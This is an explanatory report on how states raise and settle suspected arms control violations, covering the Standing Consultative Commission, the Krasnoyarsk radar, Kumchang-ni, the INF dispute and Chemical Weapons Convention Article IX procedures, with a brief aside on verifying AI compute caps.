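# Clarification Procedures and Challenge Inspections for Suspected Treaty Violations

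## What can a state do when it suspects a treaty violation but cannot prove it?

Parties to an arms control treaty can use clarification procedures and challenge inspections to deal with a suspected violation that none of them can prove. In a clarification, one state formally asks another to explain an ambiguous fact before anyone declares a breach. In a challenge inspection, the state that suspects a violation names a site, declared or not, and inspectors go there at short notice. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1972 to handle compliance questions under the SALT agreements, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against them. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for both procedures. The Organisation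 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention.

A typical case began in 1989, when satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ni, North Korea. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, suspicion deepened when it turned out that the same military crew had built Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt-class reactor. In October 1998 an opposition lawmaker in Seoul predicted that North Korea would soon make plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. A new reactor of its own would have violated the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

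The United States could not ignore the tunnels at Kumchang-ni. Congress was already threatening to stop paying for the Framework, and if the reactor was real, the United States was shipping oil to a state that was building bombs anyway. But cutting off the oil in 1998 would have been a mistake, because it would have put the plutonium freeze at risk over empty tunnels. In May 1999 a team of fourteen Americans spent three days at the site, and the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), described bare rock tunnels with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to FAS, the report conceded that North Korea could still adapt the site with substantial modifications. A second team found it unchanged a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000).

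In August 1998 the United States acted on thin evidence when it bombed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Its public case relied heavily on a soil sample containing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been there months earlier. The New York Review of Books called later court testimony partial but striking corroboration of the broader claim that al-Qaeda had been involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. The parallel is limited because the United States was responding to the bombing of two of its embassies, not to a treaty dispute. But a strike destroys much of the evidence needed to settle such questions, and the dispute over al-Shifa remains unresolved.

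Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site about a mile from the Natanz enrichment plant, is a similar unresolved case. In *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, Rodgers gave three possible explanations for the digging there: the centrifuge assembly hall that Iran had announced, a replacement site for metalworking that US strikes had destroyed elsewhere, or a secret enrichment plant. Satellite images are consistent with all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has asked for information and access but has reportedly never received a reply, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). In July 2026, President Trump threatened to bomb the site.

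The same problem would arise under a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI model. The cap would be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. A satellite could show a large new building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or running permitted ones for customers.

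### The steps short of punishment

A state that suspects a violation can take about six steps short of punishment, none of which requires proof. It does not have to take them in order. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should talk first "whenever possible", but they can demand an inspection at any point.

The mildest option is to ask privately, through an embassy or between ministers. The accused state loses little by answering, and can clear up an innocent mistake without publicity. The accuser has to reveal some intelligence, because a question precise enough to answer shows what its satellites or agents have seen. The United States tried to avoid this when it questioned Russia about the 9M729, a cruise missile that it believed broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.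 Washington raised the matter in 2013, named the missile only in late 2017 and described the violation publicly a year after that (Podvig and Woolf, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, 2019). Russia kept answering that it had seen no evidence. The treaty ended in August 2019, and Podvig and Woolf partly blame this piecemeal disclosure.

A formal request for clarification adds a deadline and a record. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state must reply within ten days and explain how its information resolves the doubt. If the request goes through the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, every party to the treaty learns of it. The accuser has then put its suspicion on record, and may look hostile or careless if the answer is convincing. The accused state must commit to an account that others can check against later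 evidence.

States can also take the question to a consultative commission, a standing body that usually meets in private and decides by consensus. The SCC was the first of several between Washington and Moscow. The accused state has to discuss technical details but may reach a settlement without admitting anything. For the accuser, the process takes time, often years, and invites countercharges. In the 9M729 dispute, Russia complained about American armed drones, target missiles and missile-defence launchers. Either side can also stall by withholding consent.

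If talks fail, outside experts can examine the evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can have the OPCW's Director-General assemble a group to review the available data and write a factual report. A technical visit goes further but needs an invitation, so the suspected state can demand something in return. In November 1998, American envoys left Pyongyang after twelve hours of talks without an acceptable offer of access to Kumchang-ni, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported. North Korea wanted $300 million. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that it settled the following March for a potato-growing project, while large shipments of American food continued. Washington insisted that the food was purely humanitarian, but NTI treats it as payment for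 access and values it at about the sum first demanded. North Korea had to let foreigners measure and film every tunnel of a site that it had linked to its national security. They found nothing, which was embarrassing for Washington, and North Korea's news agency pointed this out in a statement quoted by the Acronym Institute.

A challenge inspection does not require negotiations over entry, because the accused state agreed to such inspections when it joined the treaty. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request one at any location on another party's territory, though none ever has. The requesting state must provide the information behind its concern, and if the Executive Council finds that it abused the right, the Council considers whether it should bear some of the cost. The accused state may get only twelve hours' notice before the team reaches the border.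 It must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, and the inspectors' report, which goes to all parties, records how far it cooperated.

The last step is referral to a conference of all the parties or to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If a veto then blocks action, the accuser has shown everyone that the violation carries no penalty. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, the first such referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), thinks action is unlikely because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any Council response. Ten weeks after the referral, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites bombed in 2025,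 Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

At this stage, the accused state risks military attack, a greater danger than sanctions. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, one day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance, and Tehran now accuses Western governments of using the agency to prepare military action, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). Whether or not the charge is fair, believing it gives a government a reason to keep inspectors out.

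The weakness of this last step also affects the earlier ones. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that a high chance of detection does not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, found many more tools for dealing with violators, but also a new obstacle. Many states have little stake in a violation on the other side of the world. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

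### Ways of looking, and who can stop an inspection

These steps draw on a few basic arrangements.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | A state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to monitor another state's compliance | Satellites photographed the tunnelling at Kumchang-ni |
| Routine inspection | A scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, which implies no suspicion | IAEA inspectors visit Iran's undamaged Bushehr power plant |
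| Challenge inspection | A short-notice inspection of a named site, declared or not, at the request of a party that suspects a violation | A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could name an undeclared warehouse |
| Managed access | Rules that let the inspected state protect secrets while still showing enough to settle the question | Staff cover a control panel but let inspectors take samples from the tank beside it |
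| Red-light rule | The inspection goes ahead unless a council votes to stop it | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, three-quarters of the Executive Council must vote against within twelve hours |
| Green-light rule | The inspection goes ahead only if a council votes to approve it | Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, 30 of 51 council members must vote in favour |

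The voting rule determines whether the accuser or the accused must win votes in the council. Under a red-light rule, the accused needs a large majority to block an inspection, so abstentions help the accuser. Abstentions help the accused under a green-light rule, because the accuser needs enough votes to approve the inspection. This matters a good deal in bodies where many governments would rather not take sides between two powerful ones.

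### Three causes of suspicion

The appropriate step depends on the cause of the suspicion. The accuser may have misread a fact, the two sides may agree on the facts but interpret the treaty differently, or the accused may be cheating on purpose.

A suspicion based on a misread fact is the easiest to resolve, because the accused state benefits when the truth comes out. Questions, clarifications and technical visits are all suitable, and so is a challenge inspection if the state has secrets nearby and wants agreed rules for protecting them. Two visits to Kumchang-ni suggest that the suspicion there was of this kind.

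Inspectors are of little use in a dispute over what a treaty's text means, and a consultative commission is the natural place to settle it. According to Podvig and Woolf, many early US–Soviet complaints grew out of vague treaty language. They also describe a later case under START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces. START barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Both governments knew that the two missiles were essentially identical, so an inspection would have added nothing. Their commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container, and that these changes would count as the required difference. This could fairly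 be called tolerated cheating. Podvig and Woolf say that the missile would normally have counted as a violation, and that Washington apparently made a political choice not to pursue it.

Deliberate cheating calls for steps that do not rely on the accused state's good faith, namely a challenge inspection and, if the accused blocks it, referral. An inspection helps only if the cheater cannot clear the site in time. Inspectors who arrive a week later would still find a half-built radar but might miss a few drums of chemicals. Talks can still work if the cheater wants something else from the accuser. The Soviet Union denied for years that its radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, then agreed in 1989 to dismantle it, largely because the dispute was an obstacle to START.

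The accuser usually cannot tell at first which of these it faces. That is the best reason to start with the easiest steps, since the replies help to sort the cases. An innocent state can often give an explanation that can be checked, while a state that reads the treaty differently will tend to admit the facts and argue about the wording. Evasion is harder to interpret. North Korea stalled for months and demanded a very large payment for access to a tunnel that was empty, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Podvig and Woolf, assessing the American evidence, judged that Russia's denials over the 9M729 were probably false, but while Washington withheld that evidence, outsiders had little to test the denials against.

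### Whose inspectors?

Treaties also differ in whether inspectors come from the other party, as under the US–Soviet treaties, or from an international body such as the OPCW or the IAEA. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 inspection arrangements in 31 agreements. In treaties between two parties, 58 of 61 arrangements used the other side's inspectors. International or other outside bodies ran 21% of all the arrangements but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Thirteen is a small sample, and what treaties provide for is weak evidence of how well inspections work.

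A government trusts its own experts and can brief them on secret intelligence before they go. The accused state sees them as spies, and third countries may not believe what they report. Roberts found that many American allies doubted Washington's evidence of violations, partly because the United States had claimed in the 1980s, without proof, that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins in Asia. After the al-Shifa bombing, the Mail & Guardian reported, Arab governments asked for a UN investigation and the United States called it unnecessary. A finding by UN staff would have persuaded people who were not convinced by the CIA's soil sample.

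International inspectors are the better choice when the accuser needs other states to act on the result, but two rivals that mainly want to reassure each other can manage without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two models. The OPCW's staff carry out a challenge inspection, and the accuser may send an observer. The accused can turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal.

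## How did the Standing Consultative Commission settle some disputes and fail on others?

The SCC had no inspectors and could not request any. Its American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva and questioned each other. This cleared up most of the suspicions that either side raised in the 1970s, but it did not resolve the most serious one of the 1980s, which concerned a Soviet radar thirty storeys high in a place where the ABM Treaty did not allow it.

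The commission was responsible for two agreements from the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), both signed on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most of them underground silos. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but required it to scrap an older launcher for each one above 740. The ABM Treaty let each country defend two small areas against missiles, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, and barred both from defending their whole territory or laying the base for such a defence. The idea was that each country would have less reason to build up its missiles if the other could not defend itself against them.

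Large radars take years to build, so they would probably be the first visible sign of a forbidden defence. The treaty required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, explains that this helped to distinguish early-warning radars from "battle management" radars, which direct interceptors at incoming warheads. Neither agreement provided for inspections. Each side relied on national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

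### A meeting with no power to rule

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required the two governments to create the commission and listed its tasks. It was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", a phrase that let either side ask about something odd without alleging a breach. Each government could supply information "on a voluntary basis". The commission would also work out how to destroy surplus weapons, look into accidental interference with satellites and consider amendments to the treaty.

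A memorandum of 21 December 1972 set out how the commission was organised. Each government named a commissioner and a deputy, the two sides met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Regulations that the commissioners signed in May 1973 kept proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the censored record of a closed hearing, reprints both texts. Neither provides for votes, a judge or site visits. If one side said no, the dispute remained unresolved until someone in Washington or Moscow changed their mind.

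The commissioners spoke on instructions. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, who had made his career in missile intelligence, told the senators that after all the agencies concerned had reviewed the evidence, the president chose which questions to raise. His Soviet counterpart was General G. I. Ustinov, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976).

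The Standing Consultative Commission's first task, which involved no suspected violation, was to agree on what counted as scrapping the old launchers that the Soviet Union would retire as new submarines put to sea. Minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) record the agreed procedures. Crews had to take the missiles and launch equipment off the site, remove the silo's doors, launch tube and upper works, and leave the hole open for six months before filling it in. Reactivating a dismantled launcher had to be visible to the other side's satellites and take about as long as building a new one. Dismantling had to be complete within four months of the start of the replacement submarine's sea trials. Moscow's final wording arrived late on 18 June 1974, and the delegations initialled the documents at the Soviet mission between two and three the next morning. To avoid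 speculation, they agreed to tell the press how long they had met but not at what hour.

### The questions of the 1970s

Compliance first came up at a special session that the United States called in early 1975. By July 1979, when the State Department published a summary, the Americans had raised eight questions and the Soviets six. The Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II, a successor agreement, so it had an incentive to present the commission's record favorably. The hearing that September provides a partial check on the summary, because senators questioned Graybeal, his successor Robert Buchheim and two intelligence officials about hostile press reports.

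In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union digging silos of a new design at several missile sites and asked about them in the commission. If the silos were for ICBMs, they broke the freeze. The Soviet delegation answered that they were hardened launch-control centres, from which crews fire the missiles. Over the next two years the Americans compared that answer with new intelligence, which supported it, and they closed the matter in early 1977. The commission helped in a small but useful way by getting Moscow to make a specific claim that satellites could go on checking.

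The dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile, was more delicate. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", which meant roughly against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans concluded that an SA-5 radar had been tracking ballistic missiles. This could have been a first step towards turning an air-defence system into a missile defence, although the State Department thought the rest of the system would have needed large and visible changes. The Soviet delegation denied any such test and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict the use of air-defence radars for safety and measurement on test ranges. The United States had said the same thing in an April 1972 statement, which Graybeal conceded may have hurt the American case. The radar activity stopped soon after the United States raised the issue, but Moscow never said it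 had done anything wrong.

The Soviet Union came closest to admitting a violation over its late dismantling of old launchers. By early 1976 it had 51 to take apart and was behind schedule on 41. Washington was preparing to complain when the Soviet delegation raised the delay itself. The delegation said the work would be finished by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines start sea trials before then. According to the State Department, Moscow met both conditions. Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and it was a violation of the commission's own procedures. He did not believe the Soviet Union had ever had more usable launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed, and the CIA's Raymond McCrory had seen no evidence that it had.

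The strongest Soviet complaint was about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. The crews had long used small covers against the weather, but in 1973 they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which stayed in place for up to four weeks. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment. The United States said the shelters were there to keep out snow, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. The Soviets replied that they still could not see properly, and later added that the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman IIs, which carried one warhead, from Minuteman IIIs, which carried several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II included a ban on any shelters that impeded verification.

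In several of these cases, the accused government changed what it was doing but still insisted that it had been within its rights. The Soviet Union did the same in 1977, when it argued that the Interim Agreement did not apply to a large net it had stretched across a test silo, but then took the net down. Such concessions were easy to make because neither country gave up a weapon it wanted and both were trying to finish SALT II at the time.

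Some complaints were probably tactical. The Soviets asked about 177 abandoned American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, and Graybeal thought they did so mainly to balance American complaints. The United States sent details of what had happened to the sites, some of which it had sold. Graybeal told the senators that a Soviet official could look up the sale in the county records or walk up to the silo. Americans could not do the same in Siberia, so the United States needed answers in Geneva more than the Soviet Union did.

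The commission failed to resolve the dispute over the SS-19. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy". On the last day of SALT I, the American delegation announced that it would count any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviets said they did not agree, then deployed the SS-19, which was considerably larger. The United States objected in the commission in early 1975, but its statement did not bind the Soviet Union, so there was no agreed rule to apply. The two sides left the question to the SALT II negotiators, who were already working on a definition. SALT II made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile, and the Soviet Union kept the missile.

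Buchheim later told Senator Charles Percy that "in all cases" the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or new information had eased American concerns. This is hard to defend for the SS-19, because the Soviets did not stop and new information confirmed that the missile was as big as the Americans had feared. His claim fits the silos, the SA-5 radar and the net much better.

### Krasnoyarsk

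In 1983 American intelligence found a very large phased-array radar, a type that steers its beam electronically, under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was far from the edge of the country, and its antenna faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. An early-warning radar in that position, facing that way, would have violated the treaty. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and other objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted from its limits on large phased-array radars.

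The Soviet explanation for the Krasnoyarsk radar was a cover story. Krepon explains the choice of site using the memoir of two Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The Soviet warning network had a gap to the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure, while Krasnoyarsk was much easier and cheaper. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, and nobody involved expected much trouble.

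The CIA worked out most of this. According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), which draws on Kremlin files, CIA analysts reported secretly in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in early warning and that the Soviets had put it there to save money and be near transport. The Reagan administration said publicly that the radar was part of a system for directing missile defences. The administration was right that the radar broke the treaty but, by the CIA analysts' account, probably wrong about the radar's purpose.

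Neither side changed its position in Geneva. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) summarizes the spring session and contains the instructions that American agencies were preparing for the autumn 1985 session. In the spring, the Americans said the Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking was implausible and demanded that Moscow dismantle it. The Soviets repeated their account of its mission, argued that nobody could find a violation before the radar was switched on, and called dismantling "out of the question". For the autumn, the agencies recommended repeating the president's finding, avoiding detailed technical discussion and not renewing an earlier offer of talks between experts. If the Soviets brought nothing new, the commissioner could drop the subject for the session.

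The Soviet explanation that the radar was for space tracking was false, so it made sense to stop debating it. But by then neither delegation was using the commission to learn anything. In December 1986, Katayev (1986), a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna pointed inward. Soviet officials kept giving the Americans the same explanation.

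The Soviets next opened the radar to visitors. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take three Democratic congressmen there, along with staff, outside scientists and journalists. In four hours they took about 1,000 photographs, and they brought home samples of the concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that they found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast and at least two years of work left. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" and was unlikely ever to serve in a missile defence.

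The visitors were right that the radar was not built for missile defence, but wrong about whether it violated the treaty. The poor quality of the concrete was good evidence that the building was not a battle-management radar, which would need to survive an attack. But the treaty's rule for early-warning radars concerned location and direction, and both were clear before the visit. The State Department said that the visit changed nothing and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the violation. A week later the Senate, which had voted 93 to 2 in February to call the radar a clear violation, again demanded that the Soviets take it down, according to a Reagan report reproduced by the American Presidency Project.

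Bargaining followed, mostly outside the commission. In October 1987 Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that work on the radar would stop for a year, and Shultz repeated that the United States would accept only its dismantlement. A month later six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, listed their options in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They hoped to trade the radar against two American ones, in Greenland and Britain, which they also considered illegal. As a last resort they would dismantle the Soviet radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. They advised keeping the other American accusations out of the coming summit and said these could go to the SCC, which suggests that Moscow gave the commission little weight by then.

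That December, at Soviet invitation, a US team photographed two more disputed radars, near Moscow and at Gomel, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. But a review of the treaty in Geneva ended in August 1988 without agreement on the main dispute. The United States warned that it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In its closing statement, which the Federation of American Scientists (1988) reproduces, the United States noted that it had been urging Moscow to correct the violation for more than five years, in the SCC and elsewhere.

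Soviet officials kept looking for a way to save the building. One told the American delegate, Burns, that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying the radar, and suggested that the two countries might run it together as a deep-space tracking station, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow also offered to turn it into a space research centre and transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become one of "face", with the Soviets determined not to make the admission the Americans wanted.

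In September 1989, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning, that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and economy, and that it would be dismantled. Gorbachev confirmed this in a letter to President George H. W. Bush. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the station, which he said was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, since Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. By late May 1990 there were signs that dismantling had begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

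The commission's best chance to prevent the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar came before construction began. Article XIII allowed it to consider amendments, so the Soviet Union could have asked for an exception because of the real difficulty of building in the Arctic. The commission had already settled a dispute over a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula by agreeing which Soviet test ranges the treaty covered. The United States might have refused an exception or demanded something in return. But once Ustinov had decided to build first and explain later, Soviet representatives in Geneva could not answer questions honestly without admitting a violation. After 1983 the commission could not resolve the dispute, because both governments already knew the essential facts and the Soviet leadership did not yet want anything enough to give up the radar. Inspectors could have done little more, as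 the congressmen's visit showed. Gorbachev gave way only when the radar became an obstacle to START.

### The argument over privacy

Buchheim defended the commission on the grounds that it was private. He told the senators that Soviet officials would put up with almost any accusation in a closed room, where the word "cheating" did come up. They did not take it well "out in the street", and he said he wouldn't either. Graybeal added that private talks let governments ask about something ambiguous before newspapers could call it a violation. He wanted them to ask early, because a suspicion that nobody raises grows until it damages the whole agreement.

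The commission's secrecy had limits. Graybeal said the negotiators of the privacy rule had made clear that it gave neither commissioner a veto over what the American government published. Six congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached. In February 1978 the Carter administration published an account of the compliance questions. The Soviets objected the following month but had not formally raised the matter again as of the July 1979 report.

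Several senators were still uneasy. Edmund Muskie observed that people will believe a specific charge over a general assurance if nobody answers the charge specifically. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had written in *Reader's Digest* that Soviet violations were repeated and flagrant, which Graybeal thought stretched the facts. The columnist Jack Anderson had just accused Moscow of lying about the late launchers, which he said were not scrapped until October 1976. The officials answered Anderson's charge in a closed session with the senators, and censors cut parts of the answer from the published record. Privacy had probably helped to settle the dispute, but it also kept the public from seeing how good the settlement was.

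John Glenn worried that a president who had spent months selling a treaty to the country would be reluctant to report violations soon after it took effect. Graybeal replied that a president who believed in a treaty would want to remove any doubt at once. Both were speculating about SALT II, which the Senate never approved. Under SALT I, the United States was slow to raise some issues. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it until early 1975. McCrory said analysts had needed time to measure the missile, and Graybeal said officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem. Glenn also established that Congress did not see the minutes of the meetings where officials decided which suspicions to leave out, so it had no good way to check these explanations.

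The Reagan administration, by contrast, reported Soviet violations publicly to Congress and instructed its delegation to repeat the findings in Geneva. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, it also replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which gave more weight to on-site inspection. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse*, a thesis on the commission, that Washington played down the SCC's role between 1981 and 1985 and that press allegations of cheating made useful talks harder. The talks were also becoming less confidential. In August 1985, Gertz reported in the *Washington Times* what American officials had asked for in the commission (*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, 1985).

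The cases do not fully support either camp. The late launchers do little to support the critics' charge that the SCC concealed violations, since Moscow caught up and Congress knew about the delay. Krasnoyarsk contradicts the charge, since it was front-page news for years. The critics' complaint that settlements were too narrow has more support. Ten years after the SA-5 tests stopped, the two sides were still arguing about the Soviet practice of operating air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time. In June 1985 they signed an understanding that limited one form of this practice. By the end of September the CIA had seen no further instances of that form, but it continued to see two others that the understanding did not cover.

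That understanding also weakens the defenders' argument that public accusations made private agreement impossible, because the commission reached it during the most public dispute in its history. The SA-5 and Krasnoyarsk disputes probably went differently less because of publicity than because of what Moscow had to do to comply. It could change a testing routine quietly, but it could hardly hide the demolition of a thirty-storey building. The publicity may also have helped in the end, because it made the radar so prominent in Washington that Gorbachev could not expect a new treaty without dealing with it.

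Secrecy about intelligence did more harm than secrecy about the meetings. SALT II allowed the Soviets to encrypt the radio signals from their missile tests unless this impeded verification. When the United States complained that it did, the Soviets asked which signals the Americans needed, and Washington would not tell them. Graybeal had predicted in 1979 that any useful answer would show the Soviets what American listening posts could pick up. He had also said that he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending a compliance question. The United States could still raise the encryption question, but it could not tell the Soviets what they would have to do to resolve it.

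On this evidence, it seems sensible to keep the talks private while they last and publish the result afterwards. Graybeal leaned that way too. The Soviet Union disliked the American report of 1978 but kept attending the sessions.

### The commissions that came after

Later treaties set up similar commissions. The INF Treaty of 1987 had a Special Verification Commission, and START had its own commission, which settled the question of Russia's RS-24 missile. Both treaties also provided for short-notice inspections, so their commissions did not have to rely only on satellites and discussion.

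That advantage had gone by the time of the 9M729 dispute, because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States waited about three years after its first complaint before convening the Special Verification Commission in November 2016. The commission met again in December 2017 and settled nothing. As long as the United States would not name the missile, Russia could answer that it did not know what the Americans were talking about. The Soviet delegation had responded in much the same way in 1985, when the Americans complained vaguely about tests of new air-defence missiles.

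Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, set out the American case in November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty permitted each kind of test in some circumstances, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said were the missile and its launcher near Moscow, and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, though they would have learned little about the missile's range from a static display.

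Krepon compares the case to Krasnoyarsk, arguing that in both the military wanted something the treaty forbade and the government made up a technical excuse. He suspects that the Russian General Staff was taking back concessions Gorbachev had made over its objections, but admits this is speculation. The cases differed more in what each side stood to gain. In 1989 Moscow wanted a new treaty and had to settle the radar dispute to get it. In 2019 President Trump was ready to leave the INF Treaty, so Russia could keep its missile and let Washington take part of the blame.

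New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could each deploy, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet twice a year. It last met in October 2021. Russia called off a session in Cairo in November 2022, shortly before it was due to begin, and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the commission without a purpose. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a replacement.

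Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue when the six months were up. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, and Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that month that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. A radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk would violate no treaty today, and there is no commission in Geneva where anyone could ask about it.

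## How do states demand explanations under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a permanent staff in The Hague. The first seven paragraphs of Article IX set out how one member can question another that it suspects of keeping chemical weapons. The suspected state has to reply within days. The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) had no deadlines for answers, so Soviet delegates could repeat the same false account of the Krasnoyarsk radar for years. However, no rule in Article IX limits how long members can discuss a reply. Sudan answered its first questions about chemical weapons in June 2025, and the OPCW's Executive Council was still considering the matter in November 2026.

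### The procedure, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 commits members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to consult each other on any question about the treaty, whether directly, through the OPCW or through the United Nations. Paragraph 2 covers direct questions from one government to another, which must be answered within ten days. The government asking needs only to believe there is cause for doubt and does not have to produce evidence at this stage. The paragraph also lets any two members agree on an inspection between themselves.

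A government that does not want to ask alone can go to the Executive Council. Under paragraph 3, it can request help, including any relevant information the Council already holds. Under paragraph 4, it can have the Council question the suspected state on its behalf. The Council must forward the request through the Director-General within 24 hours. The suspected state has ten days from receipt to reply, and the Council must pass the reply back within another 24 hours, so the first round should take no more than twelve days. The Council only has to "take note" of the reply, and the government that asked decides whether it is good enough.

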